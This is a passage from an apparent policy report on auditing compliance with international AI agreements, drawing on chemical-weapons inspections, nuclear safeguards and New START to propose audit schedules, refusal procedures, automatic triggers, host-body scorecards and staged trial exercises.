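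No verification hardware is yet ready to withstand a state determined to cheat. In 2025, Baker and colleagues judged that states could probably get around both chip features and external devices until research made substantial progress. They thought interviews and whistleblower programmes could start much sooner. Harack and colleagues rated rules on data-centre computing as unverifiable at the time, but verifiable after five years of serious effort.

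*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) rates 20 mechanisms on a four-point scale from "currently deployable" to "speculative", and finds that the ones a treaty would need most are the least mature. Cloud companies' billing records are usable now, but counters built into chips to measure computation still need research. Ansari cites an estimate that these counters would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to deploy widely. Harack and colleagues are more optimistic, partly because their scheme adds separate devices to data centres and does not have to wait for new chips. Ansari also argues that equipment only has to reveal tampering, as the IAEA's does, rather than make it impossible. A host body could meet that standard sooner.

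Engineers have begun to build some of these tools. In *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, the hardware firm Amodo describes a pilot in which it is fitting network taps to a rack of Nvidia H200 chips. Lucid Computing runs a test site where a government-funded team tries to defeat the equipment and publishes its results, including failures. Amodo has a commercial interest in the field, and one rack is far smaller than a data centre with tens of thousands of chips. The results from Lucid's site will be more informative because the team attacking the equipment controls the test plan.

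Until such tools work, auditors will have to rely more on visits, documents and interviews, which expose more secrets. The first audits may therefore be the hardest for developers to accept.

### Why the chemical industry accepted inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 has no inspectorate. From 1995 to 2001, its members negotiated a protocol that would have added declarations and visits to laboratories and factories. The American drug industry opposed routine visits. In July 2001 the United States rejected the draft, arguing that it would put national security and confidential business information at risk without making cheating much easier to detect. The negotiations collapsed soon afterwards.

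Trade secrets were only part of the reason. Daley also mentions disputes over biodefence and export controls, and he draws on work by the political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe to argue that the technology made agreement harder. The same fermenter can produce beer, vaccines or a weapon, and the factory around it may contain valuable processes unrelated to weapons.

A biological sample can also be enough to reproduce the product. Someone who takes a few cells of a company's production strain may be able to grow more, just as someone who copies a model's weights has the model. A sample of an ordinary chemical usually reveals less, because a rival still has to work out how to make it cheaply.

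The chemical industry also worried about industrial espionage, yet its main American trade association supported the Chemical Weapons Convention. Its members wanted to distance themselves from poison gas. They had advised the negotiators and taken part in trial inspections, so they knew roughly what to expect, and the final text gave them managed access and the Confidentiality Annex. The convention also restricts trade in certain chemicals with countries that have not joined, and the association estimated that American companies could lose up to $600 million a year in exports if the United States stayed out.

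AI developers have as much to lose from a leak as drug companies do, and no treaty threatens their exports if they refuse inspection. But a large training run needs thousands of chips and a lot of power, which makes it easier to notice than a fermenter. Developers would probably accept audits of data centres and written procedures more readily than audits of code and weights. They would also have more reason to accept managed access if they helped to write its rules.

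### Whether more assurance must expose more

In early 1963, the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year to check a ban on underground nuclear tests, and the United States asked for seven. They never agreed, and the test ban treaty they signed that year left out underground tests. Daley uses the episode to argue that science could not have determined the right number. Each government was deciding how much uncertainty it could accept, and each knew that inspectors might also spy.

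He fears that an AI agreement would set off a vicious circle. A state worried about spying restricts what monitors can see. The other side is then less certain that the state is complying, and domestic opponents of the agreement use that doubt to demand stricter checks. These expose more, which revives the fear of spying.

Better technology does not necessarily resolve the conflict between answering auditors and protecting secrets. *Better Monitoring and Better Spying* (2021) explains that the information a state uses to check compliance can also give it a military advantage. Daley adds that software good enough to detect a banned training run could also infer a laboratory's schedule from harmless-looking records. A host also has to consider what future software might extract from the same records.

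Baker et al. and Harack et al. are more hopeful. Baker et al. outline six largely independent ways to check compliance, three of which use hardware that could keep models and data confidential. Harack et al. believe states could check computing on a very large scale while protecting everyone's privacy and security. They reach this view under pessimistic assumptions, including that armed forces use AI for secret work that the agreement also covers.

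Part of the disagreement is about what counts as a leak. The two technical studies mainly consider information that escapes through the verification system, and a well-made information barrier could keep this leakage very small. Daley also counts what an intelligence agency could infer by combining years of answers with satellite images, electricity use and job advertisements. No safeguard in an agreement can prevent such inferences, and he accepts that some leakage is unavoidable.

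How much this matters depends on what the auditors ask. If they ask whether a developer ran its safety tests before a release, ten years of yes-or-no answers would tell a foreign agency very little. If they ask whether anyone in the country has trained an undeclared model, they need information about every large cluster, which a foreign agency would also want in order to judge the country's strength. Baker and colleagues acknowledge that narrower claims need fewer checks. An agreement about developers' conduct could therefore avoid much of Daley's circle, while a limit on all large training runs would face all of it.

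The chemical weapons case suggests that the circle can stop before it destroys an agreement. American senators who feared spying won the ban on sending samples abroad and the president's power to refuse inspections. Both concessions weakened verification, but the United States joined the treaty and the inspections went ahead.

Neither side's claims have been tested on AI. Daley reasons from historical cases and says it is conjecture whether monitoring can separate secrets from evidence of compliance when the adversary is a state. He cites recent work that measured and reduced leakage in six limited verification tasks, which is encouraging, but verifying a whole agreement would involve much more. The studies with hopeful conclusions depend on equipment that engineers have yet to build or test properly.

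Daley recommends measuring leaks directly and letting the inspected side check what monitors collected, kept and passed on. A host body could start small by asking its own analysts, once a year, to reconstruct a developer's training schedule from public information and everything auditors had taken away. If they succeeded, auditors should take away less data in later audits or delete it sooner. A second team could try to hide a mock training run from the checks that the host permits. If the auditors missed it, the host would be protecting too much information.

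## Findings, disputes and refusals

Before auditors leave, they should tell the host state what they found and what they could not obtain. Chemical weapons inspections and nuclear safeguards have different procedures for this, and an AI agreement can draw on both.

### How a chemical weapons inspection ends

Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, inspectors meet the host state's officials and the plant's staff within 24 hours of finishing an inspection. They hand over preliminary findings on a standard form, with a list of every sample and copied document they are taking away. The team leader signs the form and a host state official countersigns it. The countersignature confirms only that the host has taken note of the contents, not that it accepts them. The UK government (2016) prints the blank form in its guide for plants, so managers can see in advance what inspectors must fill in.

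The inspectors finish their final report within 10 days. It may contain only facts relevant to the convention, and it must describe how well the state cooperated. An inspector who disagrees with the others can have a separate observation attached. The inspected state receives the report immediately. It cannot rewrite the report but can add written comments, which readers see alongside the findings. The report and comments must reach the OPCW's director-general within 30 days of the inspection.

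The director-general asks the state for clarification if a question is still open or if the National Authority cooperated poorly. If the answer does not settle the matter, or the facts suggest a breach, the director-general informs the OPCW's Executive Council without delay. The rules for routine inspections set no deadline for the state's answer, so a reluctant host could draw this stage out for months. Few inspections reach this stage. The OPCW (2019) recorded issues needing further attention at 13 of roughly 240 industrial inspections in 2018.

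A challenge inspection has tighter deadlines, and its reports go to more readers. Under Part X of the convention's Verification Annex, the inspection may last 84 hours unless the host agrees to an extension. The team submits a preliminary report within 72 hours of returning to its base, and the accuser, the accused and the Executive Council all receive it. By day 20 the host sees a draft of the final report and can mark confidential information unrelated to chemical weapons, though the OPCW's secretariat decides whether to remove it. The final report is due by day 30 and goes to every member state, but an appendix containing the sensitive detail stays at headquarters. Under Article IX, the Council then considers whether a breach occurred and whether the accuser abused its right to request an inspection. If there was abuse, the Council considers making the accuser pay some of the cost.

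### How nuclear safeguards report and settle disputes

Under *INFCIRC/153 (Corrected)*, the IAEA's model safeguards agreement, the agency reports inspection results to the state at agreed intervals, with no 10-day rule. It gives its conclusions after comparing the records with the material on site. Its technical conclusion is the amount of material unaccounted for, with limits of accuracy. AI auditors could report computing time the same way. Other governments would learn more from "We could not account for 3% of the chip-hours, give or take one percentage point" than from a verdict of "satisfactory".

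Under the agreement, as published by FAS, the agency may give specific information only to its Board of Governors and to staff who need it. The Board can publish summaries if the states concerned agree.

A state that disputes how the agreement applies can ask the Board to consider the question and then go to three arbitrators, whose decision binds both sides. But it cannot seek arbitration over the most serious finding, that the agency cannot verify that no material has gone to weapons. The Board can also call for urgent action while a dispute is pending. An AI agreement needs the same rule for preservation orders, so that a developer can contest an order but must keep the records in the meantime.

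### Closing an AI audit

The schedule below adapts the chemical weapons sequence to AI. It ends after 60 days because AI capabilities can change within six months, and a correction that took a year might apply to a model nobody uses any more.

| When | Step | Who acts |
|---|---|---|
| Last day on site | Written preliminary findings, each with its evidence and the auditors' confidence in it | Team leader signs; lead escort countersigns to confirm receipt |
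| Day 5 | One reply that corrects factual errors and marks unrelated secrets | Host body, after consulting the developer |
| Day 10 | Final report, with the reply annexed | Inspectorate |
| Day 15 | Correction plan, with a responsible manager and a test for each finding | Developer, under an order from the host body |
| Day 45 | Correction in place and tested | Developer, then the host body's technical lead |
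| Day 60 | Decision to close the finding, ask for more evidence or return to the site | Inspectorate |

Some findings need action before the report is written. If auditors discover on their second day that outsiders can reach the model weights, the lead escort should tell the host's security officer within the hour and the developer should fix the weakness immediately. The report can describe the weakness in detail once it is fixed.

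The wording of a finding matters because the developer will answer it line by line. "The company did not run the test" is a stronger claim than "we found no record of the test", and the company can refute the second by producing the record. If the auditors had poor access, the report should make that clear next to the findings, or other governments might read "no problems found" as reassurance.

The developer should receive every finding about itself, but not the names of employees who gave interviews. The other parties should receive the findings, the host's reply and the description of access. OPCW's *Revised Templates for Preliminary Findings and Final Inspection Reports* (2016) provides four grades of secrecy, from "unclassified" to "highly protected". An AI inspectorate could grade each finding separately, so that one secret does not prevent the rest of the report from being shared.

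### Making the developer correct the fault

Suppose the auditors find that a developer released a model without running one of its five required safety tests. Running the missing test would fix the problem only for that model. The host body also has to find out why the company's release tool let the model through, have the company change the tool, and check the next three releases. The developer may object that it has already replaced the model, but the finding should stay open if the replacement went through the same faulty procedure.

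The host body's technical lead should test the correction, for example by trying to release a dummy model with a test missing. A company memo announcing a new policy is not enough. The inspectorate, rather than the host body, should then decide whether to close the finding, because the host's government has an interest in a clean record.

The PCAOB, the American audit regulator, gives accounting firms a useful incentive to fix their quality controls. It leaves criticisms of those controls out of the public version of its report and publishes them only if the firm has not dealt with them within 12 months. An AI agreement could do the same with a 60-day limit, but it should not keep a fault confidential if other companies or countries need to protect themselves from it.

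A finding can also stay open because the inspectorate has run out of money. Deutsch (2026) reports in *US arrears leave chemical weapons watchdog facing budget crisis* that in November 2026 the OPCW was missing a quarter of its €83 million annual budget, largely because the United States had not paid, and might have to pause the destruction of banned munitions in Syria. A country that hosts many AI audits could also weaken the inspectorate by not paying, even if it admitted every auditor. Collecting contributions a year in advance would give the inspectorate time to find the money elsewhere.

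### When a company refuses

To an auditor outside a locked room, a company's refusal and a state's refusal look the same. But the host body can overcome a company's refusal with domestic law, and it cannot overrule its own government. It should deal with a company in this order:

1. The lead escort logs the request, the name of the person who refused it, and the reason.
2. The legal officer decides within two hours whether the request falls within the agreement. If it does not, the auditors can reword it or ask the inspectorate to take it up. The records stay frozen in either case.
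3. If the request is valid but would expose a secret, the developer has a day to offer a substitute that answers the auditors' question.
4. If the developer offers nothing adequate, the head of the host body orders it to comply, and the legal officer asks a judge or minister for authority to enter.
5. Officials take the auditors in, and the government seeks the penalties that the statute provides.
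6. If the auditors still have no access 72 hours after the first refusal, the host body reports this to the inspectorate as the state's own failure.

The 72-hour limit is meant to stop governments from blaming delays on slow lawsuits that they are not trying to win. International law already bars a state from using its domestic law to justify breaking a treaty. If a government acting in good faith misses the limit because a judge needs a week to decide on a warrant, the host body can show when it applied and which records it has preserved. A host body that never applied would find it much harder to argue that it was not shielding the company.

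### When the state refuses

If ministers decide to keep auditors out, the host body can still pass on their reasons in writing, keep the evidence frozen and staff its message desk. The decisions that matter then lie with the other parties:

1. The inspectorate tells them what it asked for and what it can no longer verify.
2. A party asks the refusing state for clarification. The Chemical Weapons Convention allows 10 days for an answer, and sending the messages through the Executive Council can add a day each way. If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies' *Article XI Dispute Resolution* proposes five days for AI because digital developments spread so quickly, and its drafters think even that may be too long.
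3. If the answer is inadequate, the governing council appoints experts to examine the evidence and holds a special session. Under the convention, a state whose doubts remain after 60 days can ask for a session of all the members.
4. The council decides whether verification has failed. It does not have to prove that the state cheated.
5. The parties choose a response, such as suspending the state's votes, withholding chips or suspending some of their own obligations.

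The IAEA's dealings with Iran show how an inspectorate can report what a refusal kept it from verifying, without alleging a violation or needing evidence of one. Iran restricted inspections after Israel and the United States bombed its nuclear sites in June 2025. Iran and the agency agreed in Cairo that September on how to resume them, but Iran declared the agreement terminated in November. According to the IAEA (2026), the agency wrote to Iran in January that without declarations and access it could not conclude that no declared nuclear material had been diverted.

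Collective penalties can be slow to work. The OPCW's members suspended Syria's voting rights in April 2021, after investigators found that the Syrian air force had used chemical weapons. They restored the rights in July 2026, citing a significant change in circumstances, according to Euronews' *Global chemical weapons watchdog reinstates Syria’s voting rights* (2026). The change was the rebels' overthrow of the Assad government in December 2024, to which the suspension probably contributed little.

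### Russia and New START

New START had no council that could act against either party. The United States and Russia paused inspections in March 2020 because of the pandemic. In August 2022, while the United States was trying to resume them, Russia declared its sites temporarily exempt. The treaty's joint commission for disputes could decide only if both parties agreed, and Russia postponed the commission's November meeting the day before it was due to start. President Putin suspended the treaty in February 2023.

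In March, the United States responded by ceasing to share its regular data on nuclear forces. In June, it stopped most notifications and revoked Russian inspectors' visas and the standing clearances for their aircraft. American officials called these countermeasures reversible and offered to lift them if Russia complied. Russia did not comply, and no inspection took place before the treaty expired.

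Both governments still said they would respect the treaty's limits, and Russia kept giving notice of missile launches under a separate 1988 agreement. But the United States had lost its best evidence on the warhead limit, because satellites can count missile silos but not the warheads on each missile. Similarly, satellites can find large data centres but cannot show what the chips inside are computing.

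An American-Chinese agreement based on mutual audits would have the same weakness. If China refused an audit and the United States retaliated by refusing one, both would know less. The parties could limit the damage by agreeing beforehand that notifications, record-keeping and the exchange of hashes continue even when visits stop. If visits later resumed, auditors could check the months they had missed.

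### Challenge inspections that nobody requests

Even a state with powerful allies would struggle to block a challenge inspection under the Chemical Weapons Convention. Blocking one requires a three-quarters majority of the Executive Council, or 31 of its 41 members, and neither the accuser nor the accused may vote.

Yet no state has ever made a request. The OPCW recorded none in 2018, and this was apparently still true in November 2026. That month Britain accused Russia of using riot control agents on the battlefield in Ukraine, but asked the OPCW to identify those responsible rather than requesting an inspection, according to the Department for Energy Security & Net Zero's *Statement to the 31st Session of the Conference of the States Parties*. Asking for attribution made sense because inspectors can't search a battlefield as they would a plant. It is harder to explain why the United States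 never asked for an inspection of Iran, which it repeatedly accused of violating the convention.

A state that requests an inspection has to reveal some of its evidence and perhaps how it got that evidence. If the inspectors find nothing, the accused state will claim innocence and may retaliate with its own request. The threat of inspection may also have deterred some cheating, but the lack of requests is not evidence that it did, because there would also have been no requests if the threat were useless.

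Under New START, the United States and Russia could each carry out 18 short-notice inspections a year without suspecting a violation. They carried out 328 in all before the pandemic, which suggests that states will use inspections that don't require an accusation. An AI agreement could give each party a small yearly allowance of such audits and keep challenge inspections for specific suspicions.

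The convention's voting rule would not work unchanged in the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues, which would start with the United States and China as the only members of its Executive Council. If one accused the other, the rule would bar both from voting and leave nobody to decide.

### Automatic triggers

Andersson Sundén and colleagues argue that states do not request challenge inspections when a great power backs the violator, so they propose a system in which no state has to make an accusation. A monitoring network would collect data on electricity, chip exports and cloud use, along with data that companies volunteer, and an anomaly in computing would automatically trigger an inspection.

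Patronage is only part of the explanation. Even if a violator had no patron, the risk of exposing sources or being embarrassed would deter a government from accusing it. Automatic triggers would help with those problems too, because no government would have to reveal its intelligence, and no single government would be embarrassed if an inspection found nothing.

The share of alarms that would be false depends on the threshold, and the proposal leaves calibration to later work. In a hypothetical country with 100 large computing clusters, each checked once a month, there would be about 12 false alarms a year if 1% of checks on compliant clusters raised an alarm. If there were also one real violation, and the system had an 80% chance of catching it, only about one alarm in 16 would be real. A stricter threshold might cut false alarms to 1.2 a year but catch only 40% of violations, in which case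 one alarm in four would be real.

An alarm should therefore lead first to a preservation order and a request for an explanation. A new cooling system or a month of heavy customer use might have caused it, and the host body could show this with records within five days. The inspectorate would send auditors if the explanation was inadequate.

It would be better for the governing council to decide how many false alarms a year it will tolerate and for the inspectorate's engineers to adjust the threshold to meet that number. A threshold fixed in the treaty would soon be out of date. If the council set it directly, the United States and China would each favour a rule that suited the way its own developers build data centres.

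Publishing the exact threshold would help a cheat stay just below it, but if it were secret, the host couldn't tell whether the inspectorate had moved it. The inspectorate could send every party a hash of a file containing the threshold and a long random number, included so that nobody could guess the threshold from the hash. After an alarm, an agreed group of experts could open the file and check it against the hash to confirm that the threshold had not changed. Three experts would be enough, one chosen by the host, one by the inspectorate and the third by the first two, much as arbitrators are chosen under nuclear safeguards agreements.

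Triggers would still depend on the states they monitor, because governments and companies hold most of the data. Missing data should therefore count as an anomaly. Auditors would still need the host state to let them in, even after an automatic alarm.

### The power to contest a finding

A team at an AI safety hackathon coded 128 past agreements from the Uppsala database by how much authority they gave to inspect, how heavy a reporting and compliance burden they imposed, and how far they let states challenge findings. Authority and burden rose almost together, but the power to challenge lagged behind both. Two-party agreements tended to have strong inspection and heavy duties, while broader ones offered more consultation and weaker inspection.

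Part of this pattern is unsurprising, since inspectors need something to check and agreements with inspections therefore usually require declarations too. The coding also shows whether a mechanism exists, not how strong it is or whether anyone has used it. New START's joint commission might count as a modest form of recourse, although either side could block any decision. The team acknowledges that its coding cannot show who carries the burden. The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty looks mild judging by its clauses, but it requires states without nuclear weapons to accept inspections and exempts the arsenals of the nuclear powers.

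The texts of the agreements give the claim some independent support. A state under nuclear safeguards can go to arbitration over many questions, but not over the Board finding that would harm it most. One reason for this exclusion is that a state could use arbitration to delay. An accused state has more say under the Chemical Weapons Convention, because it can comment on the draft report and take part in the Council's review.

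States with little AI industry would host few audits, but they would still have to pass a law, register computing clusters and explain alarms. Suppose an alarm concerns a country's only large data centre, which an American cloud company owns, and the records needed to explain the alarm are in California. The country's host body would have five days to answer but no power over the people who hold the records. The agreement should therefore oblige the company's home state to obtain the records by the same deadline.

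Such a country could also share a host office with its neighbours, since staffing a duty desk alone takes more than five people. If the country contests an alarm, the inspectorate could pay for an expert of the country's choice. These countries also have an interest in findings about other countries, because a dangerous model released abroad can harm them too. They could question those findings only if every party received the final reports, as happens after a challenge inspection.

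### A scorecard for host bodies

Five measures cover most of a host body's work. The figures below are invented and describe two countries that each hosted ten audits in a year.

| Measure | Country A | Country B |
|---|---|---|
| Median time to acknowledge a notice | 20 minutes | 50 minutes |
| Proposed auditors rejected | 3 of 60 (5%) | 9 of 60 (15%) |
| Median time from arrival to access | 10 hours | 20 hours |
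| Requests refused without a substitute | 2 of 200 (1%) | 12 of 200 (6%) |
| Findings closed on time | 18 of 20 (90%) | 12 of 20 (60%) |

Country A does better on every line, but its three rejections removed three of the list's four specialists in training code, while Country B's nine rejections removed only one. Country A's audits began an average of 19 hours after the auditors arrived, compared with 20 hours for every audit in Country B. Nine of Country A's ten audits began after 10 hours, but the only one prompted by a suspicion began after 100.

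Both of Country A's refusals concerned the logs of its largest training run, while Country B refused a dozen requests for material such as managers' travel records. The 18 findings that Country A closed on time were about missing signatures and old inventories. The two it left open were an undeclared computing cluster and a skipped safety test. Of Country B's eight late findings, five could not be closed until the inspectorate sent someone. Excluding those five, Country B closed 12 of 15 findings on time, or 80%.

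The inspectorate should compile the scorecard from the logs that both sides signed. It should show the slowest case beside the median, break down rejected auditors by skill and refused requests by subject, and record who caused each delay. It should also count requests that auditors withdrew, because an escort can reduce refusals by persuading auditors to drop awkward requests.

Even then, a country that hid half its data centres could get a perfect score on all five measures.

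## Starting before an agreement exists

A country can rehearse audits before any agreement binds it, to find out how its host body would perform. States held trial inspections of chemical plants and nuclear test sites years before they had to accept real ones. They have also rehearsed nuclear warhead inspections of a kind that no treaty yet requires.

### Trial inspections at chemical plants

From 1988, while diplomats in Geneva were still negotiating the Chemical Weapons Convention, more than a dozen countries held trial inspections at chemical plants in their own territory. Each government chose a plant, had officials and scientists play the inspectors, and reported to the negotiators. The American trial took place in February 1989 at a West Virginia plant owned by the Dutch company Akzo.

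Inspectors had the most trouble with plants that made many products on the same equipment, because they had to follow each chemical through the production records to check that none was missing. They also spent much of their time learning how a plant worked. Under the final convention, an initial inspection and a facility agreement deal with much of this, so that later teams know where to look.

Britain also practised challenge inspections at military sites, some of which held secrets unrelated to chemical weapons. Inspectors could not open every container in a large ammunition store, so they tried opening a random selection. British officials concluded that most sites could protect their secrets and still satisfy inspectors, and they argued for managed access in the negotiations.

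In 1984 the United States proposed inspections "anytime, anywhere", with no right of refusal. It became more cautious after its own agencies worked out what that would mean for their secret sites, and in 1991 it proposed longer delays and restricted access. The convention reflects that caution by allowing a long wait before a challenge inspection.

An obvious weakness of the trials was that most of the inspectors came from the same country as their hosts. The inspectors had no reason to steal a plant's methods, and the hosts had no weapons to hide.

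### The Joint Verification Experiment of 1988

The Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which the United States and the Soviet Union signed in 1974, limited underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons. It was still not in force in 1988, largely because the Reagan administration said it could not verify Soviet compliance. The Americans wanted to measure the size of each explosion by burying a cable near the explosive and recording how fast the shock wave crushed it. Soviet officials preferred to measure seismic waves from a distance.

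The two governments agreed to try both methods. Experts visited each other's test sites in January 1988. On 17 August the United States set off an explosion in Nevada while Soviet scientists measured it, and on 14 September American scientists measured a Soviet explosion in Kazakhstan.

The experiment did not show which method was better, because one explosion in each country was too few to establish the accuracy of either. The cable needed months of preparation, a hole close to the explosive and a lot of help from the host. It was useful only for checking tests that the host had announced, not for finding secret ones.

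In June 1990 the two governments signed a protocol that allowed both methods and added on-site inspections. It also let the host fit a device to stop the cable from picking up signals about the weapon's design. The treaty came into force that December, 16 years after it was signed. Relations had improved greatly in the meantime, so the experiment was not the only reason, but it had given both sides practice at working on each other's test sites.

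### Britain, Norway and the pretend warhead

Britain and Norway, which developed the plutonium detector with the red and green lamps, also rehearsed the visits in which inspectors would use it. In a 2009 exercise in Norway, they swapped roles, with Norway playing a nuclear-armed state and British officials playing inspectors from a state without nuclear weapons. The mock warhead contained radioactive cobalt instead of plutonium, so nobody could give away a real design.

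The inspectors could use seals and photographs to track the object through dismantlement and show that nobody had swapped it, but they could not prove that it had been a real warhead at the start. AI auditors would have the same difficulty with a log that was false from its first entry.

A second exercise, in Britain in 2010, focused on managed access. Sweden and the United States later joined the work, and the four countries ran a larger exercise at a British air force base in 2017. No nuclear-armed state has since agreed to inspections of this kind, so even a successful rehearsal may not lead to a treaty. Swapping roles would be useful for AI too, because a country with no frontier developer can play the host while officials from a country that has several learn what auditors need.

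### Joint tests by AI institutes

The British and American institutes have tested models together since late 2024, when they examined an updated version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and then OpenAI's o1 before release. In November 2024, nine governments and the European Union formed the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Its members began by running the same tests on Meta's Llama 3.1, and in 2025 they tested AI agents for fraud, leaks of private data and hacking skills. They found that small differences in settings could change the scores, so two governments could get different results from the same test.

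These exercises rehearse part of the auditors' work but almost none of the host's. Because anyone can download Llama 3.1, nobody had to respond to an audit notice, admit foreign auditors or protect the model's weights.

The American centre's agreements with developers come closer to an audit. In May 2026 it agreed with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to evaluate their models before and after release, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing* (2026). Developers may hand over versions with some or all of their safeguards removed. But these agreements are between a government and companies, and they give foreign testers no rights. Britain found in October that even a close ally can test American models only as long as Washington permits it.

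The two institutes could make their next joint test a better rehearsal for an international audit with little extra effort. British testers would send a formal notice, American officials would answer it and escort the testers at the developer's office, and both sides would sign a daily log.

### The auditors promised in the White House Accord

Six American companies have promised to hire outside auditors, and they should do so within weeks. Under the White House Accord of 29 September 2026, each company monitors its models and has an internal team check that the monitoring works. An external auditor or evaluator then assesses both the monitoring and the internal check, and an independent board committee receives the reports.

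The accord set no dates, but the White House announced some after officials met the companies on 3 December. According to the White House statement quoted in CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), by 31 December 2026 each company is to form its internal team and hire its auditor, and should announce how it will introduce its controls. The companies also committed to having "minimum internal standards for internal controls" in place by 31 January 2027 and will "aim" to have their board committees meet by then.

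As worded, the January deadline applies to the companies' own controls, not to audit standards. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord does not set a single testing method or provide for a common auditor appointed by the government. It leaves the companies to work out standards together at regular meetings. According to the National Law Review, the accord also does not define who counts as independent or require anyone to publish an audit report.

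The dates are also in an awkward order, because an auditor who starts on 1 January may have to wait a month for the standards that the company's controls should meet. OpenAI and Anthropic could presumably meet the December deadline by naming evaluators who already work inside their offices, since the accord accepts an "evaluator" as well as an auditor.

The accord could still provide useful practice. If the companies agreed, a few federal officials could accompany the auditors and record each request and how long the company took to answer it. The auditors would still report to the board. The officials would learn which records auditors ask for and which requests lawyers resist. Little of this could reach the Super Intelligence Force in time for its report, due on about 1 February. But the accord says it may make sense to turn its steps into law "over time", and whoever drafts that law will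 need such evidence.

### The American-Chinese dialogue

As of early December 2026, the dialogue between the United States and China has produced meetings and promises but no announced procedure that a host body could use. Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) reports that American and Chinese teams discussed AI during their trade consultations in September. The two presidents then agreed to set up the dialogue and the incident channel.

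On 10 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described plans to exchange practices for evaluating advanced models before release and for keeping humans in control. He did not say whether the incident channel was working (VOA, *Trump–Xi talks to test progress on trade, SI and strategic stability*, 2026). A week later, public statements still did not explain who would staff it or what should happen after an alert (EconoTimes, *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear*, 2026).

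Presidents Xi and Trump met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi called for closer coordination against AI safety risks (Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026)). The two sides agreed to draw up an action plan for relations as a whole (Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026)). The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* found no major breakthrough.

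American policy towards international oversight is discouraging. At a summit in India in February, the American delegation rejected global governance of AI (White House, *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit*, 2026). In early October, days after agreeing to the dialogue, Trump rejected calls to work with China on AI safety (The Star, *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety*, 2026). Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution considers an arms control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future" (quoted in The Straits Times, *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*).

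The dispute over chips could get in the way of even a modest trial. On 16 November the US Commerce Department restricted remote access to certain advanced chips and servers, and Beijing objected. Depending on its exceptions, such a rule might stop testers in China from running a joint test on American machines.

The incident channel is easier to start with because neither government has to admit an auditor. If the two governments exchanged a test message every week, each would know after a few months whether the other's duty officer answers at night.

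### The verification paper of November 2026

Scholars from the United States and China are already working on what auditors could check. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, which the Safe AI Forum published on 24 November, has twelve authors, including Wang Dong of Peking University and Jeffrey Ding of George Washington University. In it, Shih, Song and colleagues (2026) examine how to turn broad goals for AI governance into concrete, checkable claims, and discuss three complementary ways to check them, based on oversight, proof and infrastructure.

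Oversight-based verification would need a host body most, because it depends on people examining what a developer does. A proof-based check might rely on a mathematical proof that a computation followed agreed rules, and an infrastructure-based check might rely on equipment in the data centre. Shih and colleagues treat the three as complementary, so better equipment would not make human auditors unnecessary.

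The paper calls for more research, testing, and discussion with public authorities and industry, and considers how the two countries could develop mechanisms that both trust. It acknowledges that the mechanisms vary in maturity and does not claim to have found an arrangement that both governments would accept. It is also not an official position, but a written account that scholars from both countries accept could save a host body months of argument over terms.

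### Staged plans

Published plans for governing AI disagree about where to begin. Belfield begins with domestic regulation, under which governments would require risk assessments, approval of large training runs before they start, reports on data centre use, and checks before release. International certification and the restrictions on chips would follow. This order gives a host body time to learn from the domestic regulator, but only in a country that has one.

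Scher and colleagues begin with an agreement between the United States and China, which other states could join. Starting this way would be faster if the political will appeared suddenly, but inspectors would be beside the chips from the start, so the two host bodies would face their hardest audits in their first months.

One middle course is the limited first system that Baker recommends. Harack and colleagues argue that near-term research and state policy can reduce the costs and security worries of later agreements. Rehearsals could do the same and would be useful under either plan.

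### A trial plan in four steps

The plan below starts with people in one room and ends with auditors from a rival country. The staff numbers and pass marks are suggestions that no government has adopted.

| Step | Purpose | Staff | What drives the cost | Result that justifies the next step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paper exercise | Find decisions that nobody has the authority to make | About 20 people for two days, from the ministries, one developer and its cloud provider | Staff time and lawyers | Every decision has a named official and a deputy, and a second run meets all the deadlines |
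| Mock notice | Find out whether the office and the developer can respond in time | About eight people for half a day, once a month | Night cover, storage, interrupted engineers | Twelve notices in a row acknowledged within an hour, with deletion stopped within 30 minutes |
| Audit by a friendly state | Test access, escorts and the protection of secrets | Six auditors, six escorts and technical officers, and the developer's engineers, for ten working days | Engineers' time, secure rooms, export permissions | Auditors find at least eight of ten planted faults, and analysts cannot reconstruct the developer's secrets |
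| Reciprocal audit between rivals | Learn whether each side accepts the other's findings | Six auditors and a full host body in each country, with interpreters | Security, vetting, devices that both sides trust, negotiations | Both sides' measurements agree within a set tolerance, and both sign the record |

In the **paper exercise**, participants work through the 24-hour schedule for a notice in an afternoon. The organisers should add difficulties along the way, such as the developer's counterpart being on a plane, an auditor missing from the acceptance list, or a minister's office calling to ask for a delay. The exercise takes about 320 staff hours, not counting preparation, and a country can hold it before it has a host body or a law. If two ministries both claim the power to sign a preservation order, it is far better to find out during the exercise than during a real audit.

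The **mock notice** should arrive unannounced, sometimes at a weekend. Until a statute exists, the developer has to agree by contract to freeze a small set of records on request. A few successes prove little, because an office that failed 22% of the time would still have a 47% chance of passing three tests in a row. Its chance of passing twelve in a row would be only 5%. Twelve notices take about 384 staff hours in total, so this is the only step that a government has the staff time to repeat every month.

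In the **audit by a friendly state**, American auditors could visit Google DeepMind in London while British auditors visited a developer in San Francisco. Before each visit, the developer and the host's technical lead would plant ten faults in copies of the records, such as a missing safety test or a false date on an approval. If the auditors found only four, their finding no other faults would be weak evidence that there were none. The host would then have to work out whether the auditors lacked skill, time or access.

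Such an audit takes about 600 hours of the host's time. Brundage and colleagues estimate that a moderate-assurance audit costs $1 million or more, which is a rough guide to the other costs. Export rules apply to British auditors as well as Chinese ones, so lawyers would also get practice applying them. A friendly audit is least useful for learning how to handle distrust, because neither side expects the other to steal anything.

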